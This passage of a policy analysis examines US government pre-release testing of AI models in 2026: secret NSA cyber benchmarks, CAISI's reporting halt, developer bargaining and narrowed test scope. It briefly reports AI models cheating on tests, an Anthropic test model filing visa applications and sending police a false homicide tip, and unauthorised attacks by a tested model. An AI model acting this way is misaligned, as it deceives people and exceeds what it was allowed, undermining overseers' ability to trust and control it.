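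The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Many accounts, including the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describe this simply as a review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April. The government could have the model from 30 January, 61 days before the public. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. It also sets no minimum period for the government's access, so a developer could offer two days. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

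Counting the access period back from a planned release leaves a gap. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* points out that AI companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside learns of them. A developer could ask the government about such a model, but without a planned release, the access period would have no end date.

Section 3(c) bars officials from using Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because Trump left every agency's existing legal powers intact, including those the Commerce Department used against Anthropic that same month. Developers also can't sue to hold the government to the 30 days, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

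### When the developer can't see the test

In the nuclear project, Anthropic could at least read and use the NNSA's list of warning signs. A developer that joins the cyber framework hands over a model and may learn little more in return than whether it is covered. The developer can't run the benchmark itself, so it can't check the result or find out during training that a model is approaching the threshold.

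Small details of a test can decide the verdict. Imagine that a model is covered if it completes a simulated attack at least once in ten attempts, and that a certain model succeeds 10% of the time. Its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

If the testers allowed 30 attempts instead, the chance would be about 96%, so the model would hardly ever escape designation, compared with about a third of the time under the other rule. The NSA's real rule may be nothing like this, but any test of a system whose behavior varies between runs has a similar problem. A developer that knew the rule could estimate how likely its model was to be designated.

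The order gives developers some new reasons to take part. They help choose which partners get a model early, and some of those partners may become customers. They can also join a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and coordinate repairs. A company could also advertise that its model had completed the government's review, as the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The most valuable benefit might be the NSA's assessment itself, because the agency knows how state hackers break into networks and private testers mostly don't. But the phrase "as appropriate" doesn't guarantee the developer any of that knowledge.

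Trump told CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models for defence, where appropriate. A developer that gives the government early access may therefore be supplying a tool as well as submitting a model for testing.

### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

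The White House did not plan to publish the framework, three sources said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details. It was also unclear who the trusted partners were and whether any foreign government would qualify as one. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

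Constantin reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The framework was expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. An attacker would learn much less from such rules than from the tests. A company might still object to publication if the framework revealed concessions the company had negotiated.

The secrecy favours companies that are already involved. A start-up whose model neared the threshold would have to approach the government without knowing terms that its largest rivals had reviewed in draft. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, brought the lawsuit over the framework, and Hale reported allegations that the administration could be using it to hide manipulation and corruption. Outsiders can't easily test them without seeing the text.

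### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal revealed that CAISI had halted its public reports. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* treated the halt as a sign that the order's secrecy would spread to other testing. The timing makes a connection plausible, but the order gives CAISI no instructions.

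Members of both parties asked for explanations. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote on 26 June that CAISI should be able to publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and didn't object to its role, but he argued that published findings help other researchers and have helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent the Commerce Department a longer list of questions on 13 August and asked for answers by 1 September. Khanna (2026) asked why the government had blocked CAISI's reports, why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements, and whether it would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to research this and publish its evaluations as appropriate, but it had reportedly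 dropped the subject from its latest reports.

The halt was only partial. In July CAISI completed a report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and the report later appeared on NIST's website. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) even compared the model with named American ones, and found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. On 23 July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and they updated the assessment on 12 August.

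Both reports were about Chinese models, so officials may have meant to stop only reports on American ones, or they may have allowed exceptions. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing, which fits the centre's record in the autumn better than in the summer. In late November, the centre's page on the NIST website still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news.

Some testing material has also come out by other routes. In July, NIST announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October, the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI. The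 government evidently doesn't require every test in a dangerous field to be secret.

### The case for a secret test

A realistic test of hacking ability contains examples of how to hack. If the NSA built its tasks around unpatched software flaws, publishing the tasks would show attackers how to exploit them. If it used methods it had seen foreign spies use, publishing the tasks would also reveal to those spies which of their methods the agency had detected.

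Publishing a test's details can also spoil it. The answers can end up in training data, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it, avoiding a review while leaving most of the dangerous ability in place. Models can also cheat on tests without their developers' help, a problem CAISI has discussed on its research blog.

Public tests can still separate models clearly, at least until the solutions reach the models' training data. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model scores highest when it turns a flaw into an attack that can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 did this for none of the flaws, while the most capable models did it for 20 on average.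 But a public benchmark can't include flaws that only the NSA knows about.

A test can be secret without being classified. A laboratory can keep its tasks off the internet and still show them to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. Classification protects better against spies, but far fewer people can review the tasks. The arguments for secrecy therefore justify classifying tasks that draw on real intelligence, while ordinary confidentiality might be enough for many others.

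### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can find weaknesses in the Kimi K3 assessment because the testers described their methods. The model's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, whereas other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas. In another test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated corporate network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. Readers who know this can give the results less weight. If the NSA's benchmark has similar weaknesses, hardly anyone outside the government will be able to find them.

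Mingyan Liu's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, which appears in full in the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, describes two ways such errors could do harm. If officials wrongly designate a harmless model, its developer loses time and the government wastes resources. If they fail to designate a dangerous one, it may be released without the safeguards it needs.

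Secrecy also prevents rival developers from comparing their results. A company whose model is covered can't tell whether a competitor's equally capable model wasn't covered, or why. The companies would have to trust officials to treat them fairly, even though the same government buys from some developers and has punished one. Liu warns that developers may decide the review isn't worth the trouble if they can't examine the test or check that officials apply it consistently.

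Mistakes are harder to correct because the NSA helps write the benchmark and its director also decides which models are covered. Other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, must be consulted, but the order doesn't let them overrule the NSA. The agency may also have an interest of its own, because it spies on foreign networks and might want to use a model that is very good at hacking. The order allows for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but any limits are presumably in the unpublished framework.

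Any threshold will also need frequent revision. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once, only months after GPT-5.5 got the same score on a 32-step exercise of this kind. A threshold based on completing such an attack would soon cover models that anyone can download, and Moonshot has no obvious reason to ask the NSA for a verdict. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies are keeping the threshold up to date.

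### Would independent assessors help?

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres do the testing. A developer would give its model directly to a centre, which would run the classified benchmark and report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it didn't, or that the result was undetermined. The director of the NSA would see the report and make the final decision.

This would involve a second group of experts before the NSA reaches its verdict. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they can't depend on AI companies for money and would have less reason than a commercial tester to please a developer. A written record would also make it harder for the director to ignore a clear result without explaining why, at least to colleagues with the right clearances.

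The centres would be much less independent of the government. They depend on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The four centres that Liu names all work for agencies that must carry out the order. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would be paying for the tests, so a centre that kept contradicting the NSA would be at odds with part of its own sponsor. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated".

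The proposal also does little about faults in the benchmark itself, because the centres would test models against it but the same agencies would still write it. Asking the centres to report faulty tasks and badly chosen thresholds would be a simple improvement. Liu based the proposal on the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors do the testing and officials make the decision. Unlike cloud companies, however, AI developers could not read the standards they would have to meet.

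Cost is another difficulty. Liu estimates $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, starting with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. Even the lowest estimate for later years is twice CAISI's whole budget, for a similar number of tests. The comparison is rough, because classified testing needs expensive facilities and some of CAISI's evaluations may have been simple. Liu rejects CAISI as the assessor because it has too few staff to finish within 30 days and isn't a national-security agency. More money could solve the first problem, and CAISI could bring in cleared specialists from other agencies to help with the second.

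Liu's other proposal, for NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, is cheaper and easier to defend. It would cost about $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year to maintain. A partner would need a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to keep the model safe and a system for recording the model's use. The partner's commercial advantage would also have to match the benefit to public security, which would be hard to measure. A business relationship with the developer wouldn't disqualify a partner, but couldn't be the reason for choosing it.

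Liu bases this proposal partly on CISA's experience with an earlier partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. CISA never published clear criteria for joining it and filled the first group largely with big cloud and security companies. The agency's advisory committee later told it to explain how membership worked. The problem could recur with early access to AI models. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations already had access and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

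De Mooy would publish much more than Liu but keep the tests themselves classified. Her precedent is export control, where the government published thresholds such as encryption key length but kept its assessment methods secret. Hacking ability is harder to express as a single number. The amount of computing used in training is known in advance, but later training can add dangerous abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy therefore treats such numbers only as a first screen, to warn developers that a review may follow.

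She also wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on reviews. The arguments for secrecy apply to only a few of the things that the government could publish:

| Information | Would it help an attacker? | Would it help a developer game the test? |
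|---|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Yes, often directly | Yes |
| Exact threshold | Only slightly | Yes |
| General kinds of ability tested | Only slightly | Only slightly |
| Time limits and appeal procedures | No | No |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Hardly | No |
| Yearly numbers of reviews and their outcomes | Hardly | No |

The administration could publish everything in the last three rows without revealing how it tests a model. Publishing it would help smaller developers more than Liu's assessors would, because the assessors' reports would stay classified.

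A bipartisan group of six House members proposed a stricter approach in July. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Outside testing would no longer be voluntary for these developers, and the NSA would not choose the auditors. But the auditors would need the government's help to test for anything that depends on classified knowledge.

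## Can a government use the offer to ask developers for more?

A government that offers developers scarce expertise can try to get more in return. It could ask a developer for earlier access, a change to a model or a later launch, and warn that it will stop testing if the developer refuses. Simple bargaining theory suggests that such a warning can win small concessions but rarely large ones, and the events of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit. When the US government wanted a large concession from a developer, it used orders and contracts. There is no public sign that it ever threatened to withhold its expertise.

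### How much would a developer give up?

A developer that cooperates receives the government's expertise, worth *E* to it, and other benefits *B*, such as a better reputation. It also bears a cost *C* in engineers' time, delays and the risk of leaks. If it leaves, it gets its outside option, worth *A*, which might consist of extra private testing. The developer stays as long as

E + B − C ≥ A.

The developer's surplus is E + B − C − A, the amount by which it is better off staying than leaving. The government can't demand concessions that exceed this surplus, because the developer would then do better to leave.

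Here is an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars a year. The expertise is worth 12 to the developer and the other benefits are worth 5. Cooperating costs it 8, and extra private testing would be worth 3 to it if it left. The surplus is

12 + 5 − 8 − 3 = 6.

The developer would agree to delay a launch if the delay cost it 4, but not if it cost 7.

In practice the government may get much less than 6. The developer can bargain too, since officials want to see its unreleased models and can't insist on it under a voluntary agreement. Neither side knows the other's numbers. If officials overestimate the surplus and ask for 8, they may lose the developer's cooperation altogether.

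When a request improves the tests, the benefit to the developer offsets part of the burden, so the request uses up less of the surplus. Suppose that providing a model two weeks earlier imposes a burden of 2 on the developer, but lets the testers find more flaws, which is worth 1.5 to the developer. The request then uses up only 0.5 of the surplus. A request to change an unrelated company policy has no such benefit for the developer. A government offering expertise should therefore get deeper access to models more easily than changes elsewhere in a company's business, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given their government testers deeper access.

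### What weakens the government's position

Some expertise stays with the developer after the government has shared it. Anthropic can keep using the nuclear agency's list of indicators even if the agency never tests Claude again. Suppose 5 of the 12 in the example comes from knowledge the developer already has. The developer would keep that 5 after leaving, so leaving would be worth 8 instead of 3, and the surplus would fall from 6 to 1.

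Officials could share their knowledge in small instalments, so that the developer always has something to wait for. But the developer's safeguards would be worse in the meantime, and the public would bear part of the risk.

Better private testers also make leaving more attractive. If they improve enough to raise the outside option from 3 to 5, the surplus in the original example falls to 4. Both changes together make the developer leave even if the government asks for nothing more:

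| Situation | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Developer keeps knowledge worth 5 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Private testers improve | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Both changes | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Even with a large surplus, the government has to make the developer believe its threat. Suppose the NNSA told a company it would stop testing for nuclear risks unless the company delayed an unrelated product. If the company refused and the agency stopped testing, the government would no longer know whether the company's next model could help someone build a bomb. If the tests are worth 20 a year to the government and cost it 4, it would lose a net 16 a year by carrying out the threat. A company that works this out can refuse and expect the tests to continue.

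The government might still carry out the threat once, to show other developers that it is serious. It could also keep testing public models but stop telling the developer what it finds. The government would lose less that way, but officials might then know about a dangerous flaw and leave it unrepaired.

A government could more believably threaten to withhold help with ordinary software flaws, where the danger to the public is smaller. But a developer can buy much of that help from private firms, so it would have less reason to give in. Withdrawing the help that is hardest to replace would often put the public at the most risk.

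### Why the offer might keep its value

However, knowledge goes out of date. A new model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, so last year's test results are a poor guide to it. If the knowledge the developer keeps is worth only 2 instead of 5, leaving is worth 5 in total and the surplus recovers from 1 to 4.

Intelligence about adversaries probably goes out of date fastest, because hostile states change their targets and methods. A developer that left would keep the warnings it had already received but get no more. Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. Better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports came second for importance and was among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

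The priority ranked highest for importance was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. No company can provide that for itself. But deterrence protects every developer in the country, including any that refuse to cooperate, so a government can't easily use it to bargain with one of them.

Security clearances and classified facilities are better suited to bargaining than information is, because the government can cancel a clearance or refuse to let a model into a secure laboratory, but it can't take back a fact it has shared. Anthropic doesn't run its own nuclear evaluations of its models, so if it lost the NNSA's help, it would have no nuclear results for its next model.

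The strength of these arguments varies by field. A list of warning signs for nuclear weapons may stay useful for years because the physics changes slowly, while a report on a hacking group's methods may be out of date within months. A developer may therefore have more reason to keep returning to the government for cyber intelligence, even though the government's monopoly is stronger in nuclear weapons.

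The value of a new nuclear test also depends on whether the developer needs one. OpenAI has released models without a nuclear rating. A law requiring such a rating would make the NNSA's help much more valuable, but the government's leverage would then come partly from the law.

### The agreements outlasted a change of president

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements under President Biden and kept them under President Trump, whose officials renegotiated the terms. Under the model, this implies that both companies still expected to do at least as well by staying as by leaving.

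The companies' staying is weak evidence of how large their surplus was. Nobody has shown that the new terms were burdensome. Leaving would have saved each company some engineering time but might have annoyed a new administration, so even a company that placed little value on the expertise would have had reason to stay. Biden's memorandum on testing also stayed in force until June 2026. A much more burdensome demand would be a stronger test.

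### A small testing office moves closer to the White House

The administration gave CAISI $10 million a year and no permanent head, so it probably was not trying to make its testers indispensable. Control of the centre was also moving away from the Commerce Department. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

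The centre's informal reporting to the White House fits this plan. Two former officials described the reporting to the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried in November. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, so their account is hard to check.

These changes could make CAISI's expertise less valuable to developers. A centre that keeps losing its leaders may struggle to retain skilled testers. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry. If customers shared that fear, a good result from CAISI would do less for a developer's reputation. Cooperating might also seem riskier to developers if they worried about who in the White House would see their models' weaknesses.

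Yet a developer may find it harder to refuse a request from people who work close to the president. A move to the White House could therefore leave CAISI with less useful expertise and more political influence. If developers then conceded more, the quality of the tests would not be the reason.

By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is some evidence that OpenAI values the testing and doesn't expect the centre to use its expertise to extract burdensome concessions. OpenAI may also simply prefer dealing with one federal tester rather than many states, as its campaign for national rules suggests.

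### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the best example of a developer refusing a demand that the government cared about. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each, according to Salem. It later wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its bans on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The dispute then escalated:

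- 26 February 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- 27 February: Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says he will label the company a "supply chain risk".
- 4 March: The department formally applies the label, which stops it and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).
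- Late August: A federal judge in California calls the designation unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported.
- 25 September: An appeals court in Washington rules 2–1 for the department in a separate case about a different rule.

The Washington court's majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions that the department thought its contract covered. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

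CAISI's testing partnership with Anthropic was still going in May, more than two months after the ban, but it isn't public whether the NNSA also kept testing Claude.

Officials could have threatened to end the nuclear or cyber tests unless Anthropic dropped its bans, but there is no public sign that they did. Instead, they used the government's power as a customer, then tried to deprive Anthropic of other customers. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, ended an agreement that had made Claude available across all three branches, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

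Anthropic still refused, giving up a deal worth up to $200 million and risking further losses. A threat to withdraw the government's expertise would probably not have changed its mind unless it valued that expertise more than all of this.

The ban also shows that a government will sometimes hurt itself to punish a company. Axios pointed out that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and that NASA had used it to help plan a drive on Mars. So officials might stop testing even though they would bear the danger.

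But a government can replace a developer's product more easily than it can replace tests of that developer's models. Shortly after the ban, OpenAI announced that it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. It said the agreement included its own prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The department could get much of what it wanted from another supplier, but the government could not find out by testing OpenAI's models whether Claude could help someone build a weapon.

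### Who tests first, Washington or London?

The Office of the National Cyber Director's September request about British testing is harder to judge, because American expertise was part of what officials wanted developers to accept. Stan reported that a senior official said putting US tests first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British institute's earlier pre-release tests of American models, unless US testers had always gone first.

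The developers would have lost something useful by complying, since British testers had repeatedly found ways past OpenAI's safeguards. If American testing was valuable enough, the companies might have accepted the request to keep that testing. But Anthropic, at least, had a more obvious reason to comply.

Anthropic had already suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the June order limiting foreign access to its models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). When it later announced Mythos 5.1, it made the model available only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. The company may have kept the model from the British institute mainly to avoid another order.

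A small chance of such an order could outweigh everything in the invented example. If refusing a request brought a 10% chance of an order that would cost the developer 500, its expected loss would be

0.1 × 500 = 50.

That is more than eight times the surplus of 6 from the testing arrangement. The developer would comply with quite expensive requests, and an outsider who saw only that it complied might conclude that it badly needed the government's tests.

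A lasting restriction on British testing could also have increased the leverage Washington gets from its expertise, because a developer that fell out with CAISI could no longer have turned to the British institute. If British testing accounted for 2 of the outside option's value of 3 in the example, losing it would raise the surplus from 6 to 8. Officials cited the security of American systems, and there is no evidence that they had this effect in mind.

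The administration reversed its request less than three weeks after Politico revealed it. The Straits Times described the change as a softer stance on international AI safety work. It isn't public whether the companies or the British government pushed for the reversal.

### A pact that asked for little

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House. The signatories included Amodei, the chief executives of Google and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Under the pact, their companies would put strong internal controls in place and have an independent external auditor check them. A committee of each company's board would review the internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The pact also called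 for protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The government's expertise probably didn't persuade the companies to sign, because none of these steps involves government testing or classified knowledge. Nvidia signed even though it was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements. The pact could even reduce the government's leverage in the long run, because more work would help independent private auditors become better substitutes for government testers.

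The government's power over the companies may be part of why they signed. The pact says that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws and regulations, so signing could have been a way to show that laws weren't needed yet. But Trump promised on the same day not to hold back the technology. The companies were also already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously committed to them, so getting them to sign took little pressure. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

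### A demand for incident reports

Ten days later, officials took a harder line. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public online form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

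On 9 October the company gave details of such incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Its leaders responded with a statement ordering all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). They cited the September pact but no law, and didn't explain what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

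Anthropic reported the visa applications before the demand was made, so the demand can't explain why it reported them. It had discovered the incidents in late September, around the time it signed the pact. It may have felt bound by the pact or wanted to tell the government before officials found out for themselves. There is no sign that it was trying to protect its access to government expertise.

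The officials who made the demand had more power over developers than technical help to offer them. The task force's leaders were Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over deceptive practices; the head of the government's personnel office; and a senior Pentagon official. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, had no visible role. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) identified expertise as one of the task force's difficulties.

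Anthropic takes the government's power seriously. In an October filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, it warned that its political engagement could lead to investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions and action against its employees' visas (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Companies list even remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thought these outcomes were. But by then the company had already faced an export order and a Pentagon ban.

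Expertise could play a larger part in future reporting if the government offered it in exchange for reports, which the October statement didn't do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so the task force could respond to a developer's report with information about who had attacked it and what the attacker might try next. Developers would then have a continuing reason to report, because any that stopped would lose intelligence they couldn't buy elsewhere.

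The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, so it was still relying on companies to come forward. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that in November it discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks. The US law behind cyber information sharing was due to expire the following month.

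Officials may have decided that companies need more encouragement to report. The task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent sells AI software and is not a news organisation, so its account needs confirmation. If it is right, the government has an incentive it can offer without sharing secrets. Regulators could also withhold it from a company that stopped reporting, at much less risk to the public than ending nuclear tests.

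## Does the exchange confine government testing to security risks?

In October 2024 the US government planned to test AI models for discrimination and privacy harms as well as for help with weapons and hacking. The testing process that President Trump ordered in June 2026 covers only hacking. The exchange of secret knowledge for early access to models may have helped to narrow the tests, because the agencies with that knowledge mostly work on weapons and espionage. But the new administration's politics explain most of the change in what the tests officially cover. Britain made similar cuts but kept loss of control over AI on its list of risks.

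### What the official texts cover

Biden's list of risks to test for was the longest. In the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25; Executive Office of the President, 2024), he wanted CAISI's tests to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and autonomy, as well as privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. CAISI had 180 days to try to test at least two unreleased models, including for whether they could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other models that could. It also had to advise developers on social risks, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others.

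Commerce Secretary Lutnick shortened the list of risks in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the "demonstrable risks" and does not mention autonomy, privacy or discrimination. CAISI still had to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI.

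A month later, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guide to AI risk. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan also called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate national-security risks, mainly new kinds of cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction.

The table shows which risks each text assigns to government testing or research:

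| Risk | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | CAISI's mission, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied | No |
| Nuclear and radiological | Yes | Not named | Yes | Implied | No |
| System autonomy | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named | No |
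| Loss of control | Partly, as autonomous malicious behaviour | Only covert behaviour in adversaries' AI | Mainly research | Not named | No |
| Discrimination | Where appropriate | Not named | Not named, and NIST told to cut related references | Not named | No |
| Privacy | Where appropriate | Not named | Not named | Not named | No |
| Other social harms | Harassment, impersonation, limits on expression | Foreign influence through adversaries' AI | Chinese propaganda and censorship | Not named | No |

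A "no" in the last column doesn't mean that the government has stopped testing for that risk. Trump's order set up one process for cyber capabilities and left CAISI free to test for other capabilities. The May 2026 column is the vaguest, because NIST described the agreements only as covering "national security-related capabilities and risks". The agreements' unpublished texts may be more specific.

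For about a year CAISI had two lists, because Biden's memorandum stayed in force until June 2026. The shorter one evidently mattered more, since CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new directions.

The tests probably changed less than the lists did. In December 2024, while Biden's memorandum was in force, American and British testers published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that covered its abilities in cyber, biology, and software and AI development. The last of these has some bearing on autonomy, but none of the three concerns discrimination or privacy. Lutnick removed those subjects from CAISI's remit before it had done much public work on them.

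### What Britain dropped and what it kept

When the British government founded its institute in November 2023, it planned to evaluate AI systems' help with weapons and cyberattacks, their security, loss of control over them, and their effects on society, including bias and harm to privacy.

In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. They said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. So within four months, discrimination was no longer a focus of testing in either country.

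Britain's AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control. It kept researchers working on autonomous systems, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research into making AI systems behave as people intend, with backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The institute's account that September of its work with developers is about finding vulnerabilities and strengthening safeguards, and this other research isn't obvious from it. Anyone who judged the institute only by its exchange with companies would think its work narrower than it is.

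The institute also studies the behaviour of the models that companies give it. Its September 2026 finding about GPT-6 Astra concerned attacks that nobody had authorised, so the institute was partly testing what the model would do unasked.

### How the exchange could narrow testing

Agencies are most useful to a developer when they test for risks they already understand. The NNSA can draw on its archive to judge an answer about bomb design, but no agency has a comparable archive on loss of control over AI. Biden's plan favored the familiar risks, since it left autonomy out of the classified tests.

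The TRAINS Taskforce has the same bias. None of its founding members mainly enforces laws on discrimination, privacy or consumer protection, so it is unlikely to propose testing whether a model gives biased advice about job applicants. This bias helps to explain why the classified tests were narrow from the start, but not why the unclassified list got shorter.

Developers may also prefer testing that focuses on security risks. If a government team shows that a criminal could get past a model's filters, the company can welcome the finding and fix the filters. A report that the model deceives its users, or that managers ignored a warning, may be more awkward for the company. NIST describes CAISI's job as protecting companies from hackers, a role in which the developer is a potential victim and its own decisions aren't examined.

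Those decisions can matter a great deal. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored cybersecurity concerns its staff had raised months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack led to a class action against OpenAI, and critics argue that the company can't use the AI's autonomous actions as an excuse. A government team that tested only the finished model would not have learned about the staff's concerns.

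But the companies do let outsiders examine how their models behave. OpenAI's models went through the British tests for unauthorised attacks, and Anthropic gave METR access to study automated AI research. So developers' preferences don't rule out such tests. Those preferences probably have more influence on an office like CAISI, which has little money and depends on invitations.

Secrecy may also affect who does the testing. The US government rarely gives security clearances to foreigners, and many specialists in alignment or discrimination work at universities, where few people have them. As CAISI moves more tests into classified settings, it will rely more on people from defence and intelligence, and they will help decide what to test next.

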